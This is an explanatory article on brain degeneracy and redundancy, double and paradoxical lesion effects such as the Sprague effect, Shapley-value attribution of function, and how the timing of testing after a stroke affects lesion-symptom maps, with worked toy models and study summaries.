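Suppose that areas A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, and that an intact animal scores 100 on a test of it. Losing A costs nothing, losing B costs nothing, and losing both costs all 100 points. The interaction between two lesions is the deficit they cause together minus the sum of the deficits they cause separately:

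interaction = d(A and B) − [d(A) + d(B)]

Here d is the number of points lost. In this example the interaction is 100 − (0 + 0) = 100. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) calls such an effect superadditive and explains it by degeneracy. Other arrangements of the two areas give different results:

| Arrangement | Lose A | Lose B | Lose both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either area is enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
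| Neither area contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each area contributes half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| The behaviour needs both areas | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

If damaging area A or area B alone leaves a behaviour intact, either area may be enough to support the behaviour, or neither may contribute to it. Damaging both distinguishes these cases, because the behaviour is impaired only if it needs at least one of them. Such an impairment still doesn't show which area supports the behaviour in an intact animal. A might do so alone, with B taking over only once A is gone, or they might contribute equally.

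Nihat Ay and David Krakauer proposed in 2006 that researchers who remove part of a network should measure both how much that part had been contributing and how much the network's function changes without it. An idle area scores low on both measures, while an area whose loss the network compensates for scores high on contribution and low on change.

Two areas can show a positive interaction even when both are permissive rather than instructive. Suppose area C produces the behaviour but needs 10 units of steady excitation to work, and A and B each send it 12. Losing either input leaves the behaviour intact, but losing both stops it.

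An apparent interaction between two lesions can also be an artefact of the test. Suppose an animal starts with an ability of 100, and each lesion lowers it by 20 and the two together by 40. The effects add up, but if the animal needs 70 to pass the test, it will pass with either lesion alone and fail with both. A graded test avoids this problem because it measures how well the animal performs, not just whether it passes.

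Testing pairs of lesions can also miss redundancy if three areas can each support the behaviour, because every double lesion leaves one of them intact. Ten candidate areas form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, far more than anyone could test with surgery. A negative interaction is ambiguous too, because it can also arise when the second lesion reverses the effect of the first.

### Eye movements

The best-known double lesion in monkeys affects saccades, quick eye movements from one point to another. Schiller, True and Conway (1979), in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, attributed saccades mainly to two parallel pathways, one through the frontal eye fields in the cortex and the other through the superior colliculi in the midbrain. Disrupting either pathway alone caused only subtle deficits, but disrupting both abolished the monkeys' control of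 their saccades.

MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes one test in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots set at different angles while researchers tracked where they looked. Removing either the frontal eye fields or the colliculi on both sides had a fairly small effect. Monkeys that had completely lost both structures made practically no eye movements towards the apple, but kept picking it out and eating it. They were evidently still hungry and able to use their hands, so general illness is unlikely to explain the loss of eye movements.

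According to *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, monkeys that lost only the frontal eye fields at first neglected the opposite side of their visual field and made fewer saccades towards it. These deficits faded, whereas the deficit after the double lesion showed little recovery.

Harder tests revealed large, long-lasting deficits after loss of the frontal eye fields. In *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions* (Schiller and Chou, 1998), monkeys had to look at targets that appeared in pairs or larger groups, with varying delays between them. The colliculi can compensate for this loss when there is one obvious target, but apparently not when there are several.

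The frontal eye field and superior colliculus are an example of degeneracy, since they are built differently and are interchangeable only for some tasks. They also differ in how much they matter for attention. In *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018) silenced each structure in monkeys that had to notice a change in motion without looking directly at it. Structures of different shapes and sizes are hard to silence equally, so the researchers judged the strength of the silencing by how much the monkeys' saccades changed. Silencing either structure could impair attention, but silencing the colliculus did so when the change in saccades was only half as large.

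The pathways are not fully separate either, because the frontal eye field sends strong projections directly to the colliculus (Matsumoto, Inoue and Takada, 2018, *Causal Role of Neural Signals Transmitted From the Frontal Eye Field*). Damage to the frontal eye field therefore deprives the colliculus of input, and some of the early neglect could be diaschisis. After the colliculi are gone, signals from the frontal eye fields must take another route to the circuits that move the eyes.

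### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed formulas for both properties, based on information theory. The starting point is entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a system X and its output O is

MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

where H(X, O) is the entropy of the two taken together. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, but not which of them affects which. To find the effect of particular elements on the output, researchers inject random noise into those elements and measure the mutual information that results, written MIᴾ.

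The redundancy of a system of n elements is

R(X; O) = Σⱼ MIᴾ(Xⱼ¹; O) − MIᴾ(X; O)

Here Xⱼ¹ is the jth single element, and the sum runs over all n of them. R is the total information that the elements carry about the output when each is measured alone, minus the information they carry as a whole. It is high when the elements duplicate one another's effects. Paclet and Duprat point out that R is a net balance, because any information available only from several elements together lowers it. R can therefore be zero even when the elements carry duplicated information, if they carry an equal amount that is available only jointly.

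The degeneracy of the system is

D(X; O) = Σₖ [⟨MIᴾ(Xⱼᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MIᴾ(X; O)]

where Xⱼᵏ is the jth subset of k elements, the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. If information were spread evenly without overlap, a third of the elements would carry a third of it. D adds up how far subsets of each size exceed that share. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, print an equivalent formula with a sum over subsets, although their text correctly describes an average.

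With only two areas, R equals the interaction between their lesions. If we measure a deficit as the information lost about the output, losing A removes MI(A, B) − MI(B), losing B removes MI(A, B) − MI(A), and losing both removes MI(A, B). Subtracting the two single deficits from the joint deficit leaves MI(A) + MI(B) − MI(A, B), which is R. This assumes that B carries as much information when A is missing as when A is present but steady.

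For two areas, D is always exactly half of R, so it adds nothing. It takes at least three elements to separate the measures. Suppose an output has three independent yes-or-no features, each worth 1 bit, and three areas can influence it:

| What the areas control | Bits from one area | Bits from two | Bits from three | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls a different feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
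| Each controls two features, overlapping with the others | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All control the same single feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All control all three features | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In simulations, Tononi and colleagues found low degeneracy when all the elements influenced the output in the same way. The example fits this finding as long as the copies control only one feature. But exact copies do have some degeneracy, contrary to Paclet and Duprat's stronger claim that the terms of the formula cancel in a fully redundant system and leave none. If every subset carries the same information I, then redundancy R is (n − 1)I and degeneracy D is (n − 1)I/2. Three areas that each control everything therefore have the highest D in the table.

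A high D alone therefore does not show that a brain is using different structures for the same job. The ratio of D to R is more informative. It is one half for exact copies and two thirds for the overlapping areas in the table. Anatomists would still have to check whether the structures themselves differ, since the formulas depend only on their effects.

The measures are also hard to apply. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, calculated D for simulated networks of ten on-off units. At first, cutting connections seemed to increase degeneracy, because isolated units stopped changing and the measure could not handle constant activity. After the researchers made every unit occasionally switch at random, fully disconnected networks had the lowest degeneracy, as expected. A network of 100 units has more than 10³⁰ possible states,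 far too many for a simulation to visit, and a brain has billions of neurons.

Recent theoretical work offers ways to avoid this problem. *Shannon observables* (2025) shows that researchers can calculate the average redundancy and vulnerability of information from ordinary entropies, without choosing among rival methods of dividing information into shared and separate parts. Paclet and Duprat suggest grouping a model's parameters into a few blocks, one for each pathway, though the choice of blocks changes the result. They have not yet made the measurement.

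Whether damage seems harmless also depends on what researchers measure. Paclet and Duprat describe a 2026 model by Cattaert and colleagues, in which 12 spinal neurons control an elbow with two muscles. Without feedback from muscle-tension sensors, the model still moved smoothly, but more slowly and over a smaller range. It also never produced the three-part burst of muscle activity that normally accompanies fast movements. A researcher who checked only whether the arm moved smoothly could conclude that this feedback had no effect.

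### Combining lesions with brain scans

Researchers can't destroy a second area in a patient's brain to test whether it was compensating for the first. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, argue that neither scans of healthy people nor studies of patients' deficits can, alone, identify the different systems that can each support a task. If a healthy person uses several such systems at once, a scan shows them all active but doesn't show that any one would be enough. If a patient loses one, the others may keep performance normal, so a study of deficits misses the lost system.

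One proposal is to alternate between scanning healthy people and studying patients with brain damage. Researchers might first scan healthy people to find the areas active during a task. They would then look for patients who have lost one of these areas but can still do the task, and scan them to see which areas they use instead. The prediction is that patients who have lost both the original area and the apparent substitute should fail the task.

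*Brain regions that support accurate speech production after damage to Broca's area* describes patients with damage to the left pars opercularis, part of Broca's region, who were scanned while correctly producing made-up words. They activated most of what remained of the normal speech system, in both hemispheres. Activity was lower than normal in a part of the left sensorimotor cortex near the damage. These patients seem to have managed with what remained of the usual system, without needing an area outside it to take over.

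An area that is unusually active after damage may be compensating or responding to a harder task. *Right cerebral motor areas that support accurate speech production* reports greater activity in the right dorsal premotor cortex of patients who spoke accurately despite damage to the cerebellum. The paper suggests compensation but notes that this area also becomes more active when healthy people make demanding movements. *Enhanced left superior parietal activation during successful speech production* found extra left superior parietal activity both in patients with damage to the left striatum and in healthy people who were prone to errors, so this activity can't be specific to replacing the striatum.

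### Could degeneracy explain any negative result?

If damage to an area has no effect on behaviour, a researcher who believes the area is important can always say that another area compensated for the loss. No result could prove this claim wrong unless the researcher names the other area and says what it should do.

A useful claim of degeneracy between two areas predicts that losing both will cause a larger deficit than the sum of the deficits from losing each alone, on a test that can detect partial deficits. Losing the first area together with an equally large but unrelated one should not have this effect. If it does, the larger deficit from losing both areas could be due to the total amount of damage.

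It should also name a situation in which the two structures will behave differently, as the crab's two rhythms did under the hormone. Paclet and Duprat say their proposal would be completely refuted only if no disturbance, anywhere and over any length of time, could separate the different solutions in a model. Nobody could finish such a search, so a test needs a particular disturbance and a time limit, chosen in advance.

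Researchers should try a more sensitive test before invoking degeneracy. In the 1940s, cutting the corpus callosum seemed to have no effect on behaviour. Deficits emerged in the 1960s, when Gazzaniga and colleagues tested each hemisphere separately. Behaviour can even look normal when the circuit that produces it has changed lastingly. Paclet and Duprat describe crab neurons that lost their rhythm in unusual temperatures or high potassium and then recovered it. Back in normal conditions, the neurons looked the same as before, but they responded differently to the next disturbance.

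If the second structure could already do the job, the behaviour should also survive the sudden loss of the first. Saccades do not survive the sudden loss of both colliculi. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* cites an experiment in which large injections of muscimol into both colliculi stopped monkeys from making any saccades to visual targets. Monkeys that lost both colliculi long ago do make accurate saccades, but these are slower and start later.

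The frontal eye fields may therefore need time to compensate for the colliculi, perhaps because other circuits must learn to use signals from the frontal eye fields. Alternatively, they may be able to compensate from the start, but silencing the colliculi causes a brief disruption in the frontal eye fields or in the brainstem circuits that both structures drive. Recordings from these areas, like those from HVC in the finches, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

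## How can a second lesion reverse the effect of the first?

In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague reported that one brain lesion stopped cats responding to things in one half of their visual field, and a second lesion made them respond again. Researchers now call this the Sprague effect. It is the best-known example of a paradoxical lesion effect, where damaging or silencing part of the brain improves behaviour. In contrast, a monkey that has lost both its colliculi and its frontal eye fields is much worse off than one that has lost only one of these structures.

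### Sprague's cats

Sprague first removed the cortex at the back of the right hemisphere in cats. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the cats stopped responding to things on their left. He then removed the left superior colliculus. According to Kapur, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Positive Clinical Neuroscience*, much of this neglect then disappeared. Cutting the commissure, a bundle of fibres between the two colliculi, also restored the cats' responses.

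The missing cortex therefore can't fully explain why the cats had stopped responding. They still had the right colliculus, which normally helps a cat turn to the left. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* explains that damage to visual cortex also impairs intact visual circuits on the same side, especially the colliculus. This effect is called diaschisis, and the second lesion seems to have relieved it.

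The original explanation was that the two colliculi inhibit each other. Without its normal excitation from the cortex, the right colliculus can no longer inhibit the left one, which then suppresses it. *Seeing without a Scene* describes the same kind of interaction between whole hemispheres, in which the intact hemisphere becomes overactive and further inhibits the damaged one.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Each colliculus receives 6 units of excitation from the cortex on its own side and 6 from other sources, including the eyes. It loses half a unit for every unit of activity in the other colliculus. If R and L are the activity of the right and left colliculi, then in an intact cat

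R = 12 − L/2

L = 12 − R/2

Both equal 8. Activity can't fall below zero, and the cat turns towards a target if the colliculus on the opposite side has an activity of at least 3. Removing the right cortex changes the 12 in the first equation to 6:

| What the cat has lost | R | L | Turns to the left? | Turns to the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Right cortex | 0 | 12 | No | Yes |
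| Right cortex and left colliculus | 6 | None | Yes | No |
| Right cortex and the link between the colliculi | 6 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Cortex on both sides | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

In the model, the right colliculus can turn the cat without the cortex. It fails after the first lesion only because the left colliculus suppresses it.

Making the lesions in the opposite order produces a recovery that the two-colliculus model can't explain. In *Ibotenic acid lesions of the superior colliculus*, researchers killed the cells of one colliculus in nine cats, which then stopped responding on the opposite side for an average of at least 16.6 weeks. In some of the cats, they then removed the visual cortex of the other hemisphere. These cats started responding again on the side they had been ignoring, but immediately stopped responding on the other. The colliculus that turns the cat to the recovered side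 has no cells left, so some other structure must be able to do it.

### Which fibres have to go?

Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1989), in *Recovery from cortical blindness mediated by destruction of nontectotectal fibers*, tested whether the colliculi suppress each other directly. Nearly all the fibres that connect one colliculus to the other cross in the front half of the commissure. If these fibres carried the inhibition, cutting the front half should have restored the cats' responses. Instead, only cutting the rear half restored them.

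They also injected ibotenic acid, a toxin that kills cells but largely spares fibres of passage, into the colliculus opposite the cortical lesion, but this did not help the cats. The same cats recovered when the researchers then cut the rear half of the commissure. The important fibres must therefore start outside the injected colliculus and only pass through the commissure. Sprague's removal of the colliculus probably worked because it cut these fibres too.

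More than 40 groups of neurons on the opposite side of the brain send fibres to each colliculus. To narrow these down, Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1990), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior*, injected a tracer into one colliculus in a normal cat and in a cat whose rear commissure had been cut. The tracer travels back along fibres to the cells they come from, so cells labelled only in the normal cat probably send their fibres through the rear commissure. The researchers then destroyed the candidate groups in cats that had lost the visual cortex on the other side.

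Only damage to a small zone in the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure that inhibits the colliculus, consistently restored the cats' responses. This zone may have included some tissue just above the substantia nigra. Larger lesions of the substantia nigra did not help, even when they included this zone, perhaps because the recovered behaviour needs the rest of the structure. Destroying the substantia nigra on the same side as the cortical lesion should also reduce inhibition of the weakened colliculus, but it doesn't restore the responses, so reduced inhibition is not a complete explanation.

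These findings also raise the possibility that there is no rivalry between the two sides. Suppose the left substantia nigra sends the right colliculus a steady 6 units of inhibition, whatever the rest of the left hemisphere is doing. The right colliculus's activity is then 12 − 6 = 6 in an intact cat, 6 − 6 = 0 without the right cortex, and 6 − 0 = 6 once the inhibitory fibres are also cut. This reproduces Sprague's result without either side becoming overactive.

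### Silencing both sides

Cooling experiments make steady inhibition a less likely explanation. In *Removal of two halves restores the whole*, Lomber and Payne (1996) cooled part of the parietal cortex in one hemisphere of cats, temporarily silencing it, and the cats ignored things on the opposite side. Cooling the matching area in the other hemisphere as well largely reversed this neglect. Cooling one colliculus and then the other had the same effects. If the inhibition were steady, silencing the healthy cortex should not have helped. The amount of inhibition seems to depend on how active the healthy hemisphere is, even if the signal travels indirectly, through the substantia nigra.

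The brain might reorganise between two operations, but cooling leaves it little time to do so between the first loss and the second. The recovery therefore probably comes from connections the cat already had.

Cooling can also reverse the effects of permanent damage. In *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield* (2002), two cats had lost all the connected visual areas of one hemisphere. Cooling the parietal area in the other hemisphere restored almost normal responses across the blind half of the visual field, but cooling either of two neighbouring areas did not. The cats' responses to sounds did not change, so the cooling had not simply made them more alert. Payne, Lomber and colleagues (2003), in *Cancellation of visuoparietal lesion-induced spatial neglect*, similarly used cooling to cancel neglect after a permanent parietal lesion.

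In a third cat, the 2002 experiment cooled the surface layers of the colliculus opposite the cortical lesion. Responses returned first near the centre of the visual field and spread outwards as the temperature changed. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that killing the cells of that colliculus doesn't help. The cold may have blocked the crossing fibres as well as the cells, or the sudden loss of the colliculus may have an effect that fades after a permanent lesion, but results from one cat aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

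The reversal also occurs in rodents. *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports that silencing or damaging a frontal area on one side biased the animals in a visual change-detection task, and that suppressing the area on both sides removed the bias. The paper attributes the bias to an imbalance between the hemispheres, but notes that other areas might have compensated once both sides were silent.

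Some evidence also counts against a simple rivalry between the hemispheres. When researchers silenced the parietal area LIP in one hemisphere of monkeys, the other hemisphere did not respond too strongly to targets on its preferred side. Both hemispheres were more active when the monkeys overcame their bias, which suggests that the hemispheres also cooperate.

### Recovery through learning

A second lesion might instead help by making the brain easier to retrain. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, simulated this with a model that repeats words it hears. The first lesion weakened connections between regions, and the second, 20 trials later, weakened connections within a region. After 100 trials, the average results were:

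| Simulated damage | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| First lesion only | 62% |
| First lesion and a mild second one | 84.5% |
| First lesion and a severe second one | 34% |

The mild second lesion made the model's predictions less certain, so the model learned more from each trial. The severe one disrupted the predictions so much that most of the learning went into the newly damaged connections. Sajid and colleagues present this as an illustration of a possible mechanism, not an explanation of the animal experiments. It could explain why some patients improve gradually after a second lesion, but it does not explain well why cats improve as soon as researchers cool the other side of the brain.

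Cats can also recover through training alone. Researchers repeatedly present a light and a sound together in the blind half of the visual field, and the cats eventually respond there to lights without the sound. The rivalry model allows for this recovery too. If training raises the right colliculus's input from other sources by 3 units, from 6 to 9, its activity rises from 0 to 4 and the cat turns to the left again, even though the intact left side still inhibits the right. Training can therefore restore the balance without a second lesion, and only training would be reasonable to offer a patient.

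### Second strokes and magnetic pulses

The evidence from people with two lesions consists of case reports. Vuilleumier (1996), in *Unilateral spatial neglect recovery after sequential strokes*, describes a patient who had severe neglect after a right parietal stroke. The neglect disappeared abruptly after a second stroke damaged the left frontal eye field and the surrounding cortex. Neglect often improves by itself, but usually gradually, so the timing makes a coincidence less likely.

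Kapur and colleagues recount another case, which Weddell published in 2004. A patient with a midbrain tumour neglected the left side after damage to the right frontal lobe. When the tumour spread to the left superior colliculus, the patient began responding to both sides again. This closely resembles Sprague's experiment. The tumour then grew further, probably into the right colliculus, and the patient began to neglect the right side. This fits less well, because in a simple rivalry losing the right colliculus should impair responses to the left.

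Such cases are rare, and doctors are more likely to publish a surprising recovery than an ordinary decline. The published cases show that recovery can follow a second lesion, but not how often it does.

In the model, removing the right cortex raises the activity of the left colliculus from 8 to 12. If healthy people's hemispheres compete in the same way, suppressing one should improve attention to the same side of space (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans*, 2006). In 2001 Hilgetag and colleagues tested this by applying magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex once a second for ten minutes. Afterwards, people were better at detecting faint targets on the side of the stimulated hemisphere. When targets appeared on both sides at once, they tended to miss the one on the opposite side.

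*Testing the inter-hemispheric competition account of visual extinction with combined TMS/fMRI* (Petitet, Noonan and colleagues, 2015) repeated part of this experiment with five people. Small grey squares flashed for a tenth of a second on the left, the right, both sides or neither. After stimulation of the right parietal cortex, when people missed one of two squares, it was more likely than before to be the left one. But their overall accuracy did not change, so this experiment doesn't confirm the improvement.

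Petitet and colleagues also point out that weaker attention to the left would be enough to make people miss the left square, without any rivalry, since trials with two targets are the hardest. They therefore scanned 12 people and found that stimulation shifted the balance of parietal activity from the right hemisphere to the left. This is more direct evidence, though the balance could shift because activity fell on the right, without any overactivity on the left.

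### Other kinds of paradoxical facilitation

In 1996 the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur surveyed cases of what he called paradoxical functional facilitation, in which brain damage improves some ability. Not all of these cases involve a second lesion. A later review by Kapur and colleagues describes a patient who had great difficulty recognising objects but was better than healthy people at spotting faces hidden in a picture of a forest. It also describes patients with frontal damage who did unusually well on some problem-solving tasks.

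Some of these improvements have an explanation similar to rivalry. People with amnesia can outperform healthy people when a conscious memory competes with a learned habit and the habit gives the right answer. Healthy people also tend to remember a photograph as showing more of a scene than it did. Patients with amnesia make this mistake less often, apparently because they don't imagine as much beyond the edges. They do better only on tasks where the ability they lost would interfere, and they would do badly on most other memory tests.

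A second lesion can also ease movement problems. Kapur and colleagues cite reports of patients with Parkinson's disease whose tremor eased after a stroke in the thalamus.

### Who gets the credit when effects cancel?

If a researcher lesions one area at a time in the model cat, the right cortex seems essential for turning to the left and the left colliculus seems irrelevant. The double lesion contradicts both conclusions. In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004), Keinan and colleagues proposed combining such results using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

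Imagine silencing every area under study and then switching them back on one at a time, in a random order. Each time, record how much the score changes. An area's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v is the behavioural score, S is the set of areas already switched on, and i is the area being added. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) notes that this is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions. One is that an area gets no credit if it never changes the score, and another is that interchangeable areas get equal credit.

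In the model cat, with a score of 100 for turning to targets on the left and 0 for ignoring them, the four combinations give:

| Areas working | Score |
|---|---|
| Right cortex and left colliculus | 100 |
| Right cortex only | 100 |
| Left colliculus only | 0 |
| Neither | 100 |

Switching on the right cortex first adds nothing, because the score is already 100 with both areas off. Switching it on after the left colliculus adds 100, so its Shapley value, the average of the two contributions, is 50. The left colliculus lowers the score by 100 if it is switched on first and has no effect if it is switched on second, so its value is −50. The two values add up to zero, which is the difference between the scores with both areas on and both off.

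Zavaglia and Hilgetag (2016), in *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain*, applied the method to results from real cats. They considered the parietal area and the colliculus on each side, which gives 16 combinations of intact and lesioned areas. For turning to the left, both areas on the right had positive values and both on the left had negative ones. Nobody had tested every combination, so they predicted some of the scores. The values were not sensitive to small changes in the scores, but they depended on whether a cat with a given combination could respond.

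*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) could test many more combinations because it used a network of 19 units that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. One output unit stood for doing nothing. An input unit excited it, and an inhibitory connection from the output unit to itself kept its activity low. Cutting the inhibitory connection made the "do nothing" unit dominate, and the score collapsed. Cutting only the connection from the input unit did no harm, and cutting both connections restored the score.

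The network's connection strengths were fixed, so it could not have relearned the game. Inhibition that keeps competing units in balance is therefore enough to produce a reversal like Sprague's, without any plasticity.

Removing the whole "do nothing" unit barely affected the score either, because this removed both the inhibitory connection and the harmful input. Yet the unit had the highest Shapley value of any unit in the network, while the input connection had a large negative one. From these values, the researchers correctly identified the part of the network where the effects cancelled, which single-unit lesions had not revealed.

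A Shapley value is an average over many damaged versions of a system, most of which would never occur naturally. In the model cat, the left colliculus has a value of −50 for turning left, but an intact cat turns left normally. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that the values measure how much each part contributes, not what it does. They had to examine the activity of the game-playing network's units directly to find out why the network froze.

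## How long after a stroke should patients be tested to map function?

Experimenters can choose which parts of a cat's brain to damage or cool, but in people they have to work with whatever damage strokes cause. They mostly use lesion-symptom mapping, and the results depend partly on when the patients are tested, because a deficit that is obvious in the first week may be gone a year later.

### How lesion-symptom mapping works

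Researchers outline the damage on a scan of each patient's brain, slice by slice. Software then reshapes the scans to fit a standard brain, so that a given point in the brain is in roughly the same place in every scan. The software divides this standard brain into cubes called voxels, often one millimetre across.

The patients also take a test, such as naming pictures. At each voxel, the researchers compare the scores of patients with damage there with those of the other patients. If the patients with damage did much worse, the voxel may belong to an area that naming depends on.

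With so many comparisons, some will look convincing by chance. If a map has 500,000 voxels and researchers accept a 5% risk of error at each, about 25,000 voxels will seem to matter even if none do. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of voxels. A false discovery rate correction is instead meant to keep errors to a fixed share, often 5%, of the voxels on the final map. In a permutation correction, a computer shuffles the scores among the patients, perhaps 1,000 times, and records the strongest result anywhere in the brain each time. A result from the unshuffled scores counts only if it is stronger than 95% of these.

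Researchers often adjust for the size of the stroke too. Patients with large strokes have damage in more places and do worse on most tests, which can make almost any voxel look important.

Nobody knows the true location of most functions, so it is hard to check whether a map is right. Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, avoided this problem by combining real brain damage from 959 stroke patients with invented test scores. They picked a target region of 4.2 cubic centimetres and gave each patient a deficit proportional to how much of it the stroke had destroyed. They then checked whether mapping could find the target, and ran nearly 385,000 such analyses with different targets, patients and methods.

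The maps were not very precise. Among the analyses that tested one voxel at a time and found something significant, a third missed the target altogether. The choice of correction made some difference:

| Correction | Share of the target found | Share of highlighted voxels outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 44.6% | 97.4% |
| False discovery rate | 44.8% | 98.5% |
| Permutation | 39.9% | 90.8% |

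Much of the highlighted tissue was outside the target, partly because strokes tend to destroy neighbouring voxels together. With larger samples, the analyses found more of the target but also highlighted more tissue outside it. Methods that analyse all the voxels together matched the target's outline better but hit it less often.

These invented scores depended only on how much of the target was missing. Real patients' scores also reflect diaschisis and recovery, so the timing of the test can add further errors.

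### When half the patients recover

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have damage at a site that picture naming depends on. The other 80 patients score 90 on average. Soon after the stroke, the patients with the damage average 50, a difference of 40 points. A year later, half of them have recovered completely and average 90, while the rest still average 50. The group with the damage now averages 70, so the difference has halved to 20 points.

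If a proportion r of the damaged patients recovers completely, the late difference is

late difference = (1 − r) × early difference

The statistical evidence weakens even more than this, because the damaged patients' scores are now more spread out. A common measure of the evidence is the t statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average score, s is the standard deviation of its scores and n is the number of patients in it. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 for reasons unrelated to recovery, the results are:

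| Test | Difference | Standard deviation in the damaged group | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 15 | 10.7 |
| Late | 20 | 25 | 3.4 |
| Late, without the 10 recovered patients | 40 | 15 | 8.0 |

After a Bonferroni correction for 500,000 voxels, the early result is significant but the late one is not. A researcher who saw only the late map would miss the site, although it had the same function in all 20 patients before their strokes.

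Leaving out the recovered patients restores the difference in scores, but researchers need early test results to identify those patients. Without these results, they can't tell someone who has recovered from someone who never had a deficit. If they left out every patient who had damage at a site but a normal score, they could make almost any site look important.

Arm weakness is a useful check on this reasoning because neurologists already know that damage to the corticospinal tract causes it. Researchers who mapped arm weakness in 60 stroke patients identified the tract when they combined early scores with early scans. With late scores, they got a valid result only after excluding patients who had recovered from their initial weakness.

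### What early tests pick up

Supporters of early mapping argue from results like these that to learn what an area does in a healthy brain, we should test patients before their brains have had time to reorganise. They recommend excluding patients whose brains have swollen enough to push tissue out of place. But intact areas can work badly even before the brain reorganises.

Suppose another group has damage at a second site, which isn't itself involved in naming but keeps active an area that is. These patients average 60 in the first few days and 90 a year later, so an early map will include this site and a late map will not. The effect of the damage shrinks with time in both examples, but the maps alone can't show whether this is because other areas compensated, as in the first, or because diaschisis wore off, as in the second.

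The penumbra, where tissue is alive but gets too little blood to work, can cause the opposite error, because it looks spared on a scan that shows only dead tissue. If several patients lose their speech this way, the "undamaged" group for voxels in that area will include people who can't speak, and the area will look less important for speech than it is.

The arm-weakness result may therefore be a favourable case for early mapping. Damage to the corticospinal tract cuts the main route from motor cortex to the spinal cord, so it directly causes much of the weakness. Language and attention depend on several connected areas of cortex, so the effects of damage on distant areas could matter more.

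The argument for mapping late is that these disturbances have mostly settled by then. Golay, Schnider and Ptak (2008), in *Cortical and subcortical anatomy of chronic spatial neglect following vascular damage*, suggested that early testing might explain why researchers disagreed about which damage causes neglect. They compared 28 patients with chronic neglect with 22 who had right-hemisphere damage but no neglect. The patients with neglect more often had damage where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, in neighbouring parts of both lobes, and in the insula, an area of cortex folded deep inside the brain. But they tested patients only at the later stage, so their results can't show whether timing caused the disagreement.

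Late testing is also often easier to arrange. Newly admitted patients may be too ill for long tests, and many researchers have no access to a stroke unit.

### Neglect at two weeks and at 16 months

Testing the same patients twice is a better way to find out how timing affects the results. Karnath, Rennig and colleagues (2011), in *The anatomy underlying acute versus chronic spatial neglect*, scanned patients an average of 6.2 days after a stroke and tested them for neglect at about 12 days and again at about 491 days. They used the early scans to map the damage associated with neglect at both times, so changes in the scans can't explain differences between the two maps.

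Only about a third of the patients who had neglect at first still had it at the second test. Even so, damage to many of the same areas predicted neglect at both times: the upper and middle parts of the temporal lobe, the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), and a nearby band of fibres. Timing alone therefore probably doesn't explain why other researchers disagree about the temporal lobe's role.

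Damage to the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting the temporal and frontal lobes, was critically related only to chronic neglect. This damage may hinder recovery more than it causes neglect, perhaps by cutting off areas that could have compensated. A map made long after a stroke can therefore gain sites as well as lose them, because it combines areas needed for the function with those needed for recovery.

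Tissue that the stroke did not damage can also affect late scores. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten describe a 1986 study by Levine and colleagues of nine patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Those whose cortex had shrunk before the stroke recovered poorly from neglect over the next three to five months. So two patients with identical stroke damage could have different late scores if the rest of their brains differed in condition.

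Some sites disappear from the map when patients are tested later. *The Prognosis of Allocentric and Egocentric Neglect* (Chechlacz, Rotshtein and colleagues, 2012) analysed early scans from 160 stroke patients. Frontal lobe damage was associated with neglect within three months of the stroke, but not after nine months. The frontal lobe might normally help direct attention, with other areas taking over after it is damaged, or frontal damage might temporarily disturb attention areas elsewhere. The maps fit both explanations, as they did in the naming examples.

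Late maps might also differ because the patients who come back for testing have different damage. *From acute neglect to chronic constructional deficits* provides some evidence against this. Its separate groups of acute and chronic patients had similar damage, with no significant difference in its size or in which fibres it disconnected, but the relationship between damage and behaviour differed substantially between the groups.

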